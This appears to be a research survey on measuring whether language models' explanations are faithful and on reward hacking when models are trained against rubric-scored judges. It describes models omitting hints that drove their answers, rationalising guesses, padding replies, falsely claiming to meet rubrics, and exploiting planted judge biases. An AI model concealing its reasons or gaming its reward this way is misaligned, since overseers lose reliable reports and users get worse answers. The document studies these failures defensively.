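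Many reasoning models produce private thinking before a separate answer for the user, and some of the missing admissions appear in that thinking, which the judge may not receive. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer. A careful judge could find these admissions if the developer also gave it the thinking. In another 11.8%, the model acknowledged the hint in neither place, so access to the thinking would not help the judge find an admission.

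Even checking whether a chain of thought mentions the hint is difficult. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was as low as κ = 0.06, barely above chance. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a small judge to detect mentions. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the chains mentioned the hint, and a judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with the labels 84% of the time.

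A model's answers also vary from run to run, so one changed answer proves little. Suppose an assistant advises against ibuprofen in 90 of 100 runs with the doctor's remark and in 20 of 100 without it. As many as 20 of those 90 answers might have been the same without the remark, so the developer can conclude that it made the difference in at least 70 of them but can't tell which ones.

### Damaging the reasoning

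In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes first. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. For example, one question required 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model arrived at 6% and chose the option 4.67%.

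If damaging the steps in this way doesn't change the answer, the model may have reached it without needing them. The scores below are 0 when damage never changes the answer and increase with how often it does.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score, reasoning cut short | Score, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
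| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The scores fall almost steadily as accuracy without reasoning rises, and the three sets left out of the table fit the pattern. A model that can answer a science question immediately will usually give the same answer after someone deletes its reasoning. Its explanation may still be faithful, because the written steps might match what the model does internally. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this, and they intended each test to rule out one way of being unfaithful, not to prove that an explanation is faithful. They also replaced the reasoning with dots, which did not improve accuracy. This is evidence against the worry that the model uses the extra text only as time to compute. Rewording the reasoning made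 little difference, which is evidence against the model hiding information in its choice of words.

Lanham and colleagues found that scores rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell, which suggests that the most capable models explain themselves least faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned this interpretation, and later work cites it as showing that a model's score largely tracks its accuracy.

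### Predicting the model from its explanation

An explanation that reports the real causes of a decision should help a reader predict what the model will do in new cases. Researchers call this simulatability. The reader can be a person or another model.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, used a language model as the reader. The explanations concerned three programs that play Crafter, an open-world game. One program seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model explained a program's behaviour in a given situation, and the reader derived five predictions from the explanation, each about what the program would do after a particular change to the situation. The researchers then made the changes and ran the program. The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that came true, so the reader proposes the tests but the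 program's behaviour determines the results.

| How the language model wrote the explanation | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| From general knowledge | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| With standard tools for explaining models | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| With the tools, then reflecting on its draft | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| With the tools, then testing the claims in its draft | 0.97 | 0.46 |

The explanations differ little in fluency, which a judge model scored, but a great deal in faithfulness. Reflection didn't help because the model was only rereading its own text. In the last row, the model split the draft into claims and tested the doubtful ones on the program. If the draft said the program made a pickaxe to gather iron, the model could remove the iron from the scene and see whether the program still made a pickaxe. When the researchers scored matched drafts together, testing scored 0.22 higher than reflection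 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28).

An explanation that makes a few simple claims may score higher than one that describes a whole strategy, because it leads to easier predictions. The same model wrote the explanations and made the predictions, and no people took part. The model was explaining other programs, so the results do not show how well a language model explains its own answers.

A reader can also predict correctly without help from the explanation. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on programs that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, where guessing scores 0.5. Explanations written from general knowledge scored 0.74, slightly more than the 0.70 for explanations with tested claims. The language model probably knew which facts tend to predict diabetes and guessed that the program used them. A developer can measure what an explanation adds by comparing readers who have seen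 it with readers who haven't, or by using a model whose behaviour is hard to guess.

### How people labelled FaithCoT-Bench

These experiments mostly show how often a model's explanations are faithful, but a user usually wants to know whether a particular explanation is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for that question. It contains over 1,000 chains of reasoning that four models wrote in answer to questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Two experts in model reasoning labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful.

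The experts' instructions told them to read the question, the reasoning and the final answer, then decide. They did not rerun the models with a cue removed. Shen and colleagues say openly that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, so they used visible signs as a substitute. They list eight:

| Suspected problem | Visible signs |
|---|---|
| The model chose its answer first and justified it afterwards | Arguing mainly for the chosen option; barely discussing the others; changing earlier conclusions to fit the answer; confidence without support |
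| The steps do not really lead to the answer | Skipped steps; unexplained reversals; weak or irrelevant reasons; mostly invalid steps |

Skipped steps were the most common sign, at about 24% of cases, followed by one-sided argument at about 20%. Most of these signs are faults of coherence, step validity or completeness. They may well be more common in unfaithful explanations, but a faithful explanation can also skip a step.

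One labelled example shows how uncertain the inference can be. A model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it never stood for anything, and chose the right answer. The experts labelled this unfaithful because, in their view, the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. Another reader could find the steps consistent, and neither reading shows what made the model choose that answer.

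The two experts' final labels agreed closely, with κ between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject, though the experts had discussed their disagreements before this measurement and discarded the cases they could not resolve. The agreement shows that they applied a common standard, but it does not show that the standard identifies what caused an answer.

Shen and colleagues compared eleven methods of detecting unfaithful chains, including random guessing. A prompted judge had the highest F1 in 15 of the 16 combinations of subject and model. Its F1 was generally lower on chains from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on chains from two small open models, which the researchers take as a sign that unfaithful chains from stronger models are harder to detect. However, F1 also tends to fall when fewer chains are unfaithful. On algebra, random guessing had an F1 of 37% to 41% on the small models'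 chains and 10% to 14% on chains from the other two models.

### What a judge's agreement with the labels consists of

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) later reanalyzed the benchmark in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* to find out what the detectors were detecting. They first noticed that unfaithful labels were much more common when the answer was wrong.

| Final answer | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
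|---|---|---|
| Correct | 682 | 107 |
| Incorrect | 281 | 233 |

A detector that flagged every chain with a wrong answer as unfaithful would do fairly well here, with an AUROC of about 0.70. It would flag 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains (69%) and correctly leave 682 of the 963 faithful ones unflagged (71%), and the AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is the average of these two rates. This is only a baseline, since it requires the answer key and ignores the reasoning.

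The researchers then ran GPT-4o-mini as a judge on all 1,303 chains. They gave it the question, the answer options and the full response, but not the correct answer, and it scored unfaithfulness from 0 to 100. They compared its scores with several automatic measures on the 633 labelled chains for which the benchmark's release included step-removal scores. The table gives the AUROC of each against the experts' labels.

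| Detector | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, all 1,303 chains | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Judge, the 633 chains | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Number of steps that earlier text does not support | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Effect of removing steps, as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
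| Effect of removing steps, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |

The judge beat the baseline, but none of the automatic measures did. The judge also beat chance among correct answers alone and among incorrect answers alone, so it can't have relied only on spotting wrong answers. On incorrect answers, none of the automatic measures was detectably better than chance.

The judge's drop from 0.830 on correct answers to 0.679 on incorrect ones comes partly from the mix of questions. Biomedical questions, on which it did poorly, make up 29% of the incorrect answers but only 1.5% of the correct ones. Within subjects, the average drop was 0.109, compared with 0.152 overall. On algebra the judge did almost as well on incorrect answers (0.880) as on correct ones (0.905), while on common misconceptions it fell from 0.724 to 0.604. The judge probably also does worse because a chain with a wrong answer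 usually contains a visible fault whether or not it is faithful, so finding a fault no longer helps it tell an honest mistake from a rationalised one.

On incorrect answers, the judge's AUROC was 0.60 for chains from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.66 for chains from GPT-4o-mini. Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend on how common unfaithful chains are, so the higher score for GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence against the idea that unfaithful chains from stronger models are harder to detect.

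These figures come from one small judge and one prompt, and the labels have changed between releases. Shen and colleagues' paper counts 185 unfaithful chains with correct answers. The later release, which Angdembay and colleagues used, has only 107, even though it has more labelled chains. In the older count, 52% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, compared with 69% in the later release. The older labels are no longer public, so nobody can recompute the results with them.

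### Why removing steps gives the wrong ranking

The benchmark's step-removal measure is a relative of the tests that Lanham and colleagues designed. For a chain of *T* steps that ends in the answer *a*, it is

score = (1/*T*) Σ |*P*(*a* | all steps) − *P*(*a* | all steps except step *i*)|,

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the answer after reading the steps, and the sum runs over every step *i*. A high score should mean a faithful chain, because the answer depends on what the model wrote.

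Two invented chains of three steps both reach correct answers. In the first, the model solves an easy problem. It gives its answer a probability of 0.98 with all the steps, and 0.95, 0.97 and 0.96 when each step is removed in turn. The differences are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02, so the score is 0.02. In the second, the model can't solve the problem and writes steps to support a guess. The probability is 0.90 with all the steps, and 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50 when each is removed, so the score is 0.40. The measure therefore rates the rationalised guess as far more faithful than the genuine solution.

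Among correct answers, chains labelled faithful averaged 0.230 and chains labelled unfaithful averaged 0.405. Because the unfaithful chains scored higher, the AUROC is 0.349, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can still recover the answer if any one step is removed, while a model that has built an argument to support an answer needs every step.

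The researchers found the same reversal on chains they had made with hints, where it did not depend on the experts' opinions. But the honest chains in that set all came from problems the model had solved without a hint, where removing a step should matter least. The result supports the proposed mechanism more than it shows that the measure fails in general.

The experts and the measure may be assessing different things, so an AUROC of 0.349 does not prove that the experts were right and the measure wrong. If a model would have given the same answer without the written steps, then in one sense those steps did not cause the answer, however sound they look. Whichever is right, a developer should not treat the results of step removal as the correct answers when testing a judge.

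### Visible signs and invisible causes

An AUROC of 0.782 is consistent with the limit described at the start, that a judge cannot tell two explanations apart when their text is identical. The limit also applies to the experts, because they read the same kind of text as the judge. Their labels can't contain more information about what caused an answer than the text and their own knowledge of such models provide, so a judge can match the labels very well without knowing much about the causes. The judge's prompt also described several of the signs that the experts looked for, such as steps that do not support the answer. The agreement shows that the judge and the experts flag the same explanations. It would show that those explanations are unfaithful only if the signs are reliable, which the labels can't establish.

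Angdembay and colleagues give an example of a chain with no such signs. Llama 3.1 8B got an algebra problem wrong, answering E. When the researchers asked again and added that they thought the answer was B, which was correct, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A judge given only the question and this derivation has no visible reason to doubt it.

The model may not have needed the hint, though. The researchers collected 185 such chains from it, but it solved 59% of the same questions when asked once more without a hint. It failed only 47 of the 185 in both of two further attempts. Some of the derivations may therefore be honest solutions that the model found on its second try. The study reports no judge scores for these chains. Those scores would have tested the judge better than the experts' labels did, at least on the 47 hardest problems.

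A developer can help the judge by including in *C* the assistant's answers with and without the doctor's remark, preferably from many runs. The judge then only has to check whether the explanation mentions a cue that affected the answer. But the developer has to think of the cue first. Testing the doctor's remark doesn't show whether the patient's age or the order of the sentences also affected the answer.

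Another option is to examine the model's activations. Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it reread its own chains. On incorrect answers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.66 against the experts' labels, compared with 0.60 for the judge, and combining the two gave 0.70. The probe's scores were almost unrelated to the judge's, so the two were detecting different things. This result is based on 144 chains from one model. The probe was also trained on the experts' labels, so it may have learned their labeling habits instead of what caused the answers.

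### Disputes over the tests

Researchers disagree about what planted cues show. Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful as far as it goes. Any short explanation leaves out some of what happened inside the model. Suppose the assistant would have approved ibuprofen if the user had not mentioned either the doctor or the warfarin, with either omission alone being enough. An explanation that cites only the warfarin then omits one cause but still gives a real one, unlike an explanation that cites a reason that played no part.

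On three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of chains unfaithful. But replacing those same chains with dots often changed the answer, so the chains had some influence on it. The share of chains that passed this second test exceeded 20% in many settings and reached 60% in one.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question and measured the chance that at least one of *k* mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 for one model at *k* = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. The chance hardly rose for two less natural kinds of hint. They take the rise as a sign that the model often lacked room to mention the hint.

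That conclusion is weak, because the chance of at least one mention rises with *k* anyway. If each explanation had an independent 15% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would be 1 − 0.85<sup>16</sup>, or about 93%. With a 0.5% chance each, it would be about 8%. A difference in base rates could produce both the steep rise and the flat line. A mention in one of 16 explanations is also little help to a user, who normally reads only one.

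Their third argument separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *p*(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the two effects are

direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original reasoning) − *p*(question, original reasoning),

indirect effect = *p*(question, reasoning written with hint) − *p*(question, original reasoning).

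The indirect effect measures how far the reasoning alone moves the model towards the hinted answer, with the hint removed from the question. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models, so the reasoning influenced the answer even though it did not mention the professor.

This shows that the reasoning influenced the answer, but not that it reported what had shaped the reasoning. A paragraph about stomach bleeding could lead almost any assistant to advise against ibuprofen, including one that wrote the paragraph only because a doctor had said no to the drug. If a faithful explanation has to report the cause, the omission of the doctor's remark still matters. Zaman and Srivastava seem right on the narrower point that the hint test shows whether a model reports one known influence, and that a developer shouldn't treat the result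 as a score for faithfulness in general.

Angdembay and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva in which tests that work by damaging the reasoning did worse than chance on cases built so that the researchers knew which explanations were faithful. Angdembay and colleagues also examined a common shortcut for making test data: giving a model the correct answer and telling it to write a justification. Probes could recognise these justifications in all seven models. But probes trained on them in two of the models were no use for finding the chains that the experts had labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on chains made with hints did better in one of the two. A judge that catches justifications written to order may therefore miss those that arise without such an instruction. This comparison again relies on the experts' reading.

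### The reasons a judge gives for its own verdict

Judges write explanations too, and developers often read them to find out why a text scored badly. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested these explanations by changing labels that should not matter. They showed five small open judges pairs of summaries with the same content, both written by the same model. The label on one summary said a language model had written it, and the label on the other named an older kind of system.

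In one test, each judge gave a verdict with the summaries' labels swapped and then saw the correct labels. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time. The summaries had not changed, so the merits cited in the second explanation cannot account for the reversal. Some judges may have changed their verdicts only because they had to decide again, and the study reports no comparison to show how many.

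The direct evidence about the explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues found that when the verdict stayed the same, the explanation's wording fitted the label about 43% of the time for Mistral 7B, 25% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B and at most 10% for the others. We can't tell how much of this the labels caused without the same measurement on explanations written with no labels. They also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their formula, changes that large would require the two explanations to have strongly opposed meanings, which is implausible when both explain the same verdict on the same texts.

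The researchers also had the judges write notes with quotations from the texts, then score the texts using only those notes. The share of verdicts that changed after the labels were corrected fell to between 5% and 22%. When the judges saw no labels, this procedure also made them call a tie on 82% to 94% of the pairs, whereas the ordinary prompt produced almost no ties. A tie is a sensible verdict on two equivalent summaries, but the test gives little idea of how the procedure would work when one text is better.

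A stated reason can still be useful to a developer. If a judge's output lists the patient's ulcer as missing from an explanation, the judge has evidently detected the omission. To find out whether the omission lowered the score, the developer has to add the ulcer to the explanation and run the judge again.

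## Training against rubrics that miss part of quality

In the tests so far, the explanations stayed the same while judges scored them. When a developer uses the scores to choose between explanations, or to train the model that writes them, the explanations change, including in ways the judge does not score.

### Keeping the best of sixteen

Suppose an assistant writes 16 replies to the same question and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Developers call this best-of-N selection, with N = 16 in this case. Let *S* be the judge's score and *U* a property that it does not score, such as factual correctness or whether the reply conceals what drove the answer. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. If they are jointly normal with correlation *ρ*, then

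*U* = *ρS* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *E*,

where *E* stands for everything that affects *U* independently of *S*. Choosing the highest *S* leaves the average of *E* at zero, so *U* changes by *ρ* times as much as *S*. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77.

| Correlation with the judge's score | Average gain in the score | Average change in the unscored property |
|---|---|---|
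| +0.3 | +1.77 | +0.53 |
| 0 | +1.77 | 0 |
| −0.3 | +1.77 | −0.53 |

The judge's score rises by the same amount in all three cases, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell them apart. Drawing more replies makes any rise or fall in the unscored property larger. With 100 replies, the best score averages 2.51, and the unscored property moves by 0.75 instead of 0.53.

### How a helpful correlation turns harmful

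The correlation describes replies that the assistant already writes. Selection only picks among those replies, but training changes what the assistant writes, which can change the correlation. For example, replies that list more risks of a drug might also tend to be more accurate, because the assistant lists more risks and makes fewer mistakes when its training covered the drug well. A judge that counted risks would then be useful for selection. But if training rewards the count, the assistant can learn to list risks for every drug, including risks that don't apply.

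*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem in employment contracts. One of its examples is teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. In the paper's model, how burdensome the work is depends on the total attention a worker gives to all tasks, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward should be. The best contract can even be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, which for a developer would mean not training on the score at all.

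A language model's replies involve trade-offs. For example, a reply that covers everything can't also be short. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a machine that optimises only some of the properties a person values, when all of them draw on limited resources. If the process settles, every omitted property ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could still lower that property and use the freed resources to raise one it optimises.

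Training against a rubric that misses part of quality can improve quality before reducing it. Suppose completeness *c* and accuracy *a* are limited by *c*² + *a*² = 100, quality is their sum, and the rubric rewards only completeness. If *c* starts below *a*, quality rises until the two are equal, at about 7.1 each, then falls as *c* keeps increasing.

| Stage | Completeness | Accuracy | Quality |
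|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Midway | 7 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the eventual loss has no limit. Roughly, any extreme change must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted property must be able to fall far enough. Real training stops much earlier, and an untrained model may have room to improve on several properties at once. The theory therefore explains why quality could decline, but it doesn't predict how soon.

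### Training on medical and science rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a decline in models trained on rubrics. For each criterion *k*, with weight *w*<sub>*k*</sub>, a judge decides whether it applies to the reply (*g*<sub>*k*</sub> = 1) or not (*g*<sub>*k*</sub> = 0). Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The reward is

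*R* = [Σ<sub>*w*>0</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*g*<sub>*k*</sub> + Σ<sub>*w*<0</sub> |*w*<sub>*k*</sub>|(1 − *g*<sub>*k*</sub>)] / Σ|*w*<sub>*k*</sub>|,

so a reply earns credit for including what it should and for avoiding faults.

A hypothetical rubric for the warfarin question gives 5 points for explaining the bleeding risk, 3 for naming a safer painkiller, 2 for suggesting a pharmacist, and −2 for making a false medical claim. The penalty is scored by giving 2 points to replies that avoid false claims, so the maximum is 12. A short reply that explains only the bleeding risk and says nothing false scores (5 + 2)/12, or 0.58. A longer reply that meets all three positive criteria but makes a false claim scores 10/12, or 0.83.

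The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts in one set of runs and 19,800 science prompts in another. Every prompt had its own rubric. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and training made the replies with above-average rewards more likely. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies with the same rubrics but did not influence training.

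On replies from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science.

The panel consists of models, so the researchers compared its grades with those of human experts on a separate set of replies. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The panel's members scored 79.4 to 81.3, the weak judge 74.5 to 76.3 and the strong judge 80.1 to 80.2. By this measure, the panel grades better than the weak judge and about as well as the strong one.

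### Credit for criteria that the reply did not meet

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share of them, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

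The judges had both the requirement and the reply, so they made these mistakes by overlooking information they had. In 36.0% of the 53,447 cases, the judge gave credit when the reply met only part of a requirement that had several parts. In 34.6%, it credited something that the reply had left unstated or unsupported, much as judges overlook missing steps in a chain of reasoning. In the other 29.4%, it accepted content that was related to the criterion but did not meet it. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

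The rise from 39% to 65% may partly reflect slower progress. Once a model stops improving, fewer new credits reflect real gains, so the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of them even if the model has learned no new way to mislead the judge. But the model trained with the weak judge also got worse late in training on a separate test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450 while the weak judge's own scores kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

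The problem also occurred in larger models. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credits that were wrong again rose by about 25 percentage points.

### What the rubrics left out

Judge error does not explain everything. The researchers compared the original medical model with the one trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. It also rated the replies from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

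| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the reversal to what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the reply to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for criteria that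 reward safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

A stronger judge can't fix this kind of failure, since it may apply every criterion correctly and still reward a padded reply if the rubric has no criterion for padding. The developer has to add one, and the judge can apply it because the padding is visible in the reply. False claims are harder to deal with, because even a judge with the right criterion may lack the facts to apply it.

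Replies nearly tripled in length during training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the researchers compared replies to the same prompt at different stages, those that met more of the "include this" criteria contained more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the error rate was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). The lower ratings for factual correctness may therefore mostly reflect longer replies, since the rating scale was based on the number of false claims rather than their share of all claims.

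The judges without the rubrics had their own instructions, which were to rate conciseness and relevance separately and to rate a short, accurate reply above a longer list with several errors. These instructions favour the original model. The reversal therefore shows that the instructions and the rubrics reward different things. It counts against the training only if the instructions describe quality better than the rubrics do, which is probably true for a patient who wants to know whether to take ibuprofen.

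The evidence for the proposed cause is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. Nobody trained a model on the same rubrics with more weight on avoiding errors. Each setting also had only one training run.

The same models showed a smaller reversal on HealthBench, where overall ratings without the rubric fell by 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. The paper connects this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight concerns correctness or things to avoid. But the models never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them when giving these ratings, so the smaller drop must have another cause, such as the different prompts.

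### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal in medicine and attributed it to using a weighted sum of separate criteria as the reward. With such a sum, a reply can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. On 300 medical cases, naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

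The study trained Qwen3-4B and tracked two HealthBench scores, both graded by a language model. Coverage used each prompt's own criteria. Appropriateness used separate physician criteria that were not used in training, such as whether a reply clearly states an emergency referral. When training used the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. The trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters in reply to a prompt that mentioned only that a baby had a fever, and the reply failed both of the physicians' criteria.

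The researchers then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the reward combined them. In one version, a group of criteria earned credit only if the reply met all of them. In the invented warfarin rubric, suppose one group contains the bleeding risk and the absence of false claims, and another contains the painkiller and the pharmacist. The short reply still earns 7/12, or 0.58, but it now outscores the longer one, which loses credit for the first group and earns 5/12, or 0.42.

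| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, replies 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

A failure clause cancels a group's credit if the reply does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

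This is stronger evidence about causes than the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, because only the way of combining the criteria changed and each figure averages three runs. But grouping the original criteria recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and even the best version stayed 17 points below the untrained model, so the other explanation remains possible. With the rewritten groups, replies were still about three times as long as the untrained model's, because adding material could earn credit from another group.

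The length of the replies may have caused some of the damage, although the paper rules this out because shortening them barely helped. The model trained on the weighted sum wrote replies four times as long as the untrained model's, so a 42% cut still left them more than twice as long.

In the same kind of test, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. In medicine, copying example answers worked better than any of these rewards and raised appropriateness to 66.3, although the model's score on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%.

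### Judges with a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a bias themselves. Their reward was an ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 whenever the reply had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format.

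They trained Qwen3-4B on each feature with two sets of prompts, one on health and one on following instructions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two, it may have produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it.

The researchers also measured how often each feature appeared in good replies during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good replies than in bad ones.

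| Prompts | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

In both sets, the model exploited a feature sooner when the feature was more common in good replies. This is probably because training for good replies also made the feature more common, which gave the model more chances to earn the bonus. So a correlation that helps at first can speed up the later harm. But there were only six runs, and the experiment did not test a strongly helpful correlation, because no feature had an odds ratio far above 1.

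The damage varied among the three exploiting models. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a bonus scored 47.4. The model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, but the other two scored 43.2 and 44.4, slightly above the untrained model.

Self-praise also occurs without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly wrote that its replies met the rubric, even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation. Late in training, all eight replies received full credit on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could not rank them. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges also give high scores to empty assurances and generic safety advice. *OPD Before RL* regraded the replies with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion, and removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. The quotation requirement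 checks whether a reply contains what the rubric asks for, but it can't reveal which qualities the rubric omits.

Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that looks for exploitation by comparing early and late replies in the training logs, without access to the bonus. Its estimate of when exploitation began was within 16 steps in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the other. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

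### Dropping criteria at random

If a model learns tricks because every training step rewards meeting the same criteria, a developer can vary the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random share of the criteria at each step, kept at least three, and scored all replies to a prompt on the same remaining subset.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge on prompts outside the training data. Without dropout, the two judges' scores first rose together. In medicine, the stronger judge's score then peaked around step 240 and declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

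| Subject | Criteria dropped | Highest score | Average, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower average than dropping none (27.7), probably because the remaining criteria covered too little. Giving more weight to the criteria on which replies differed most gave an even lower average (27.0).

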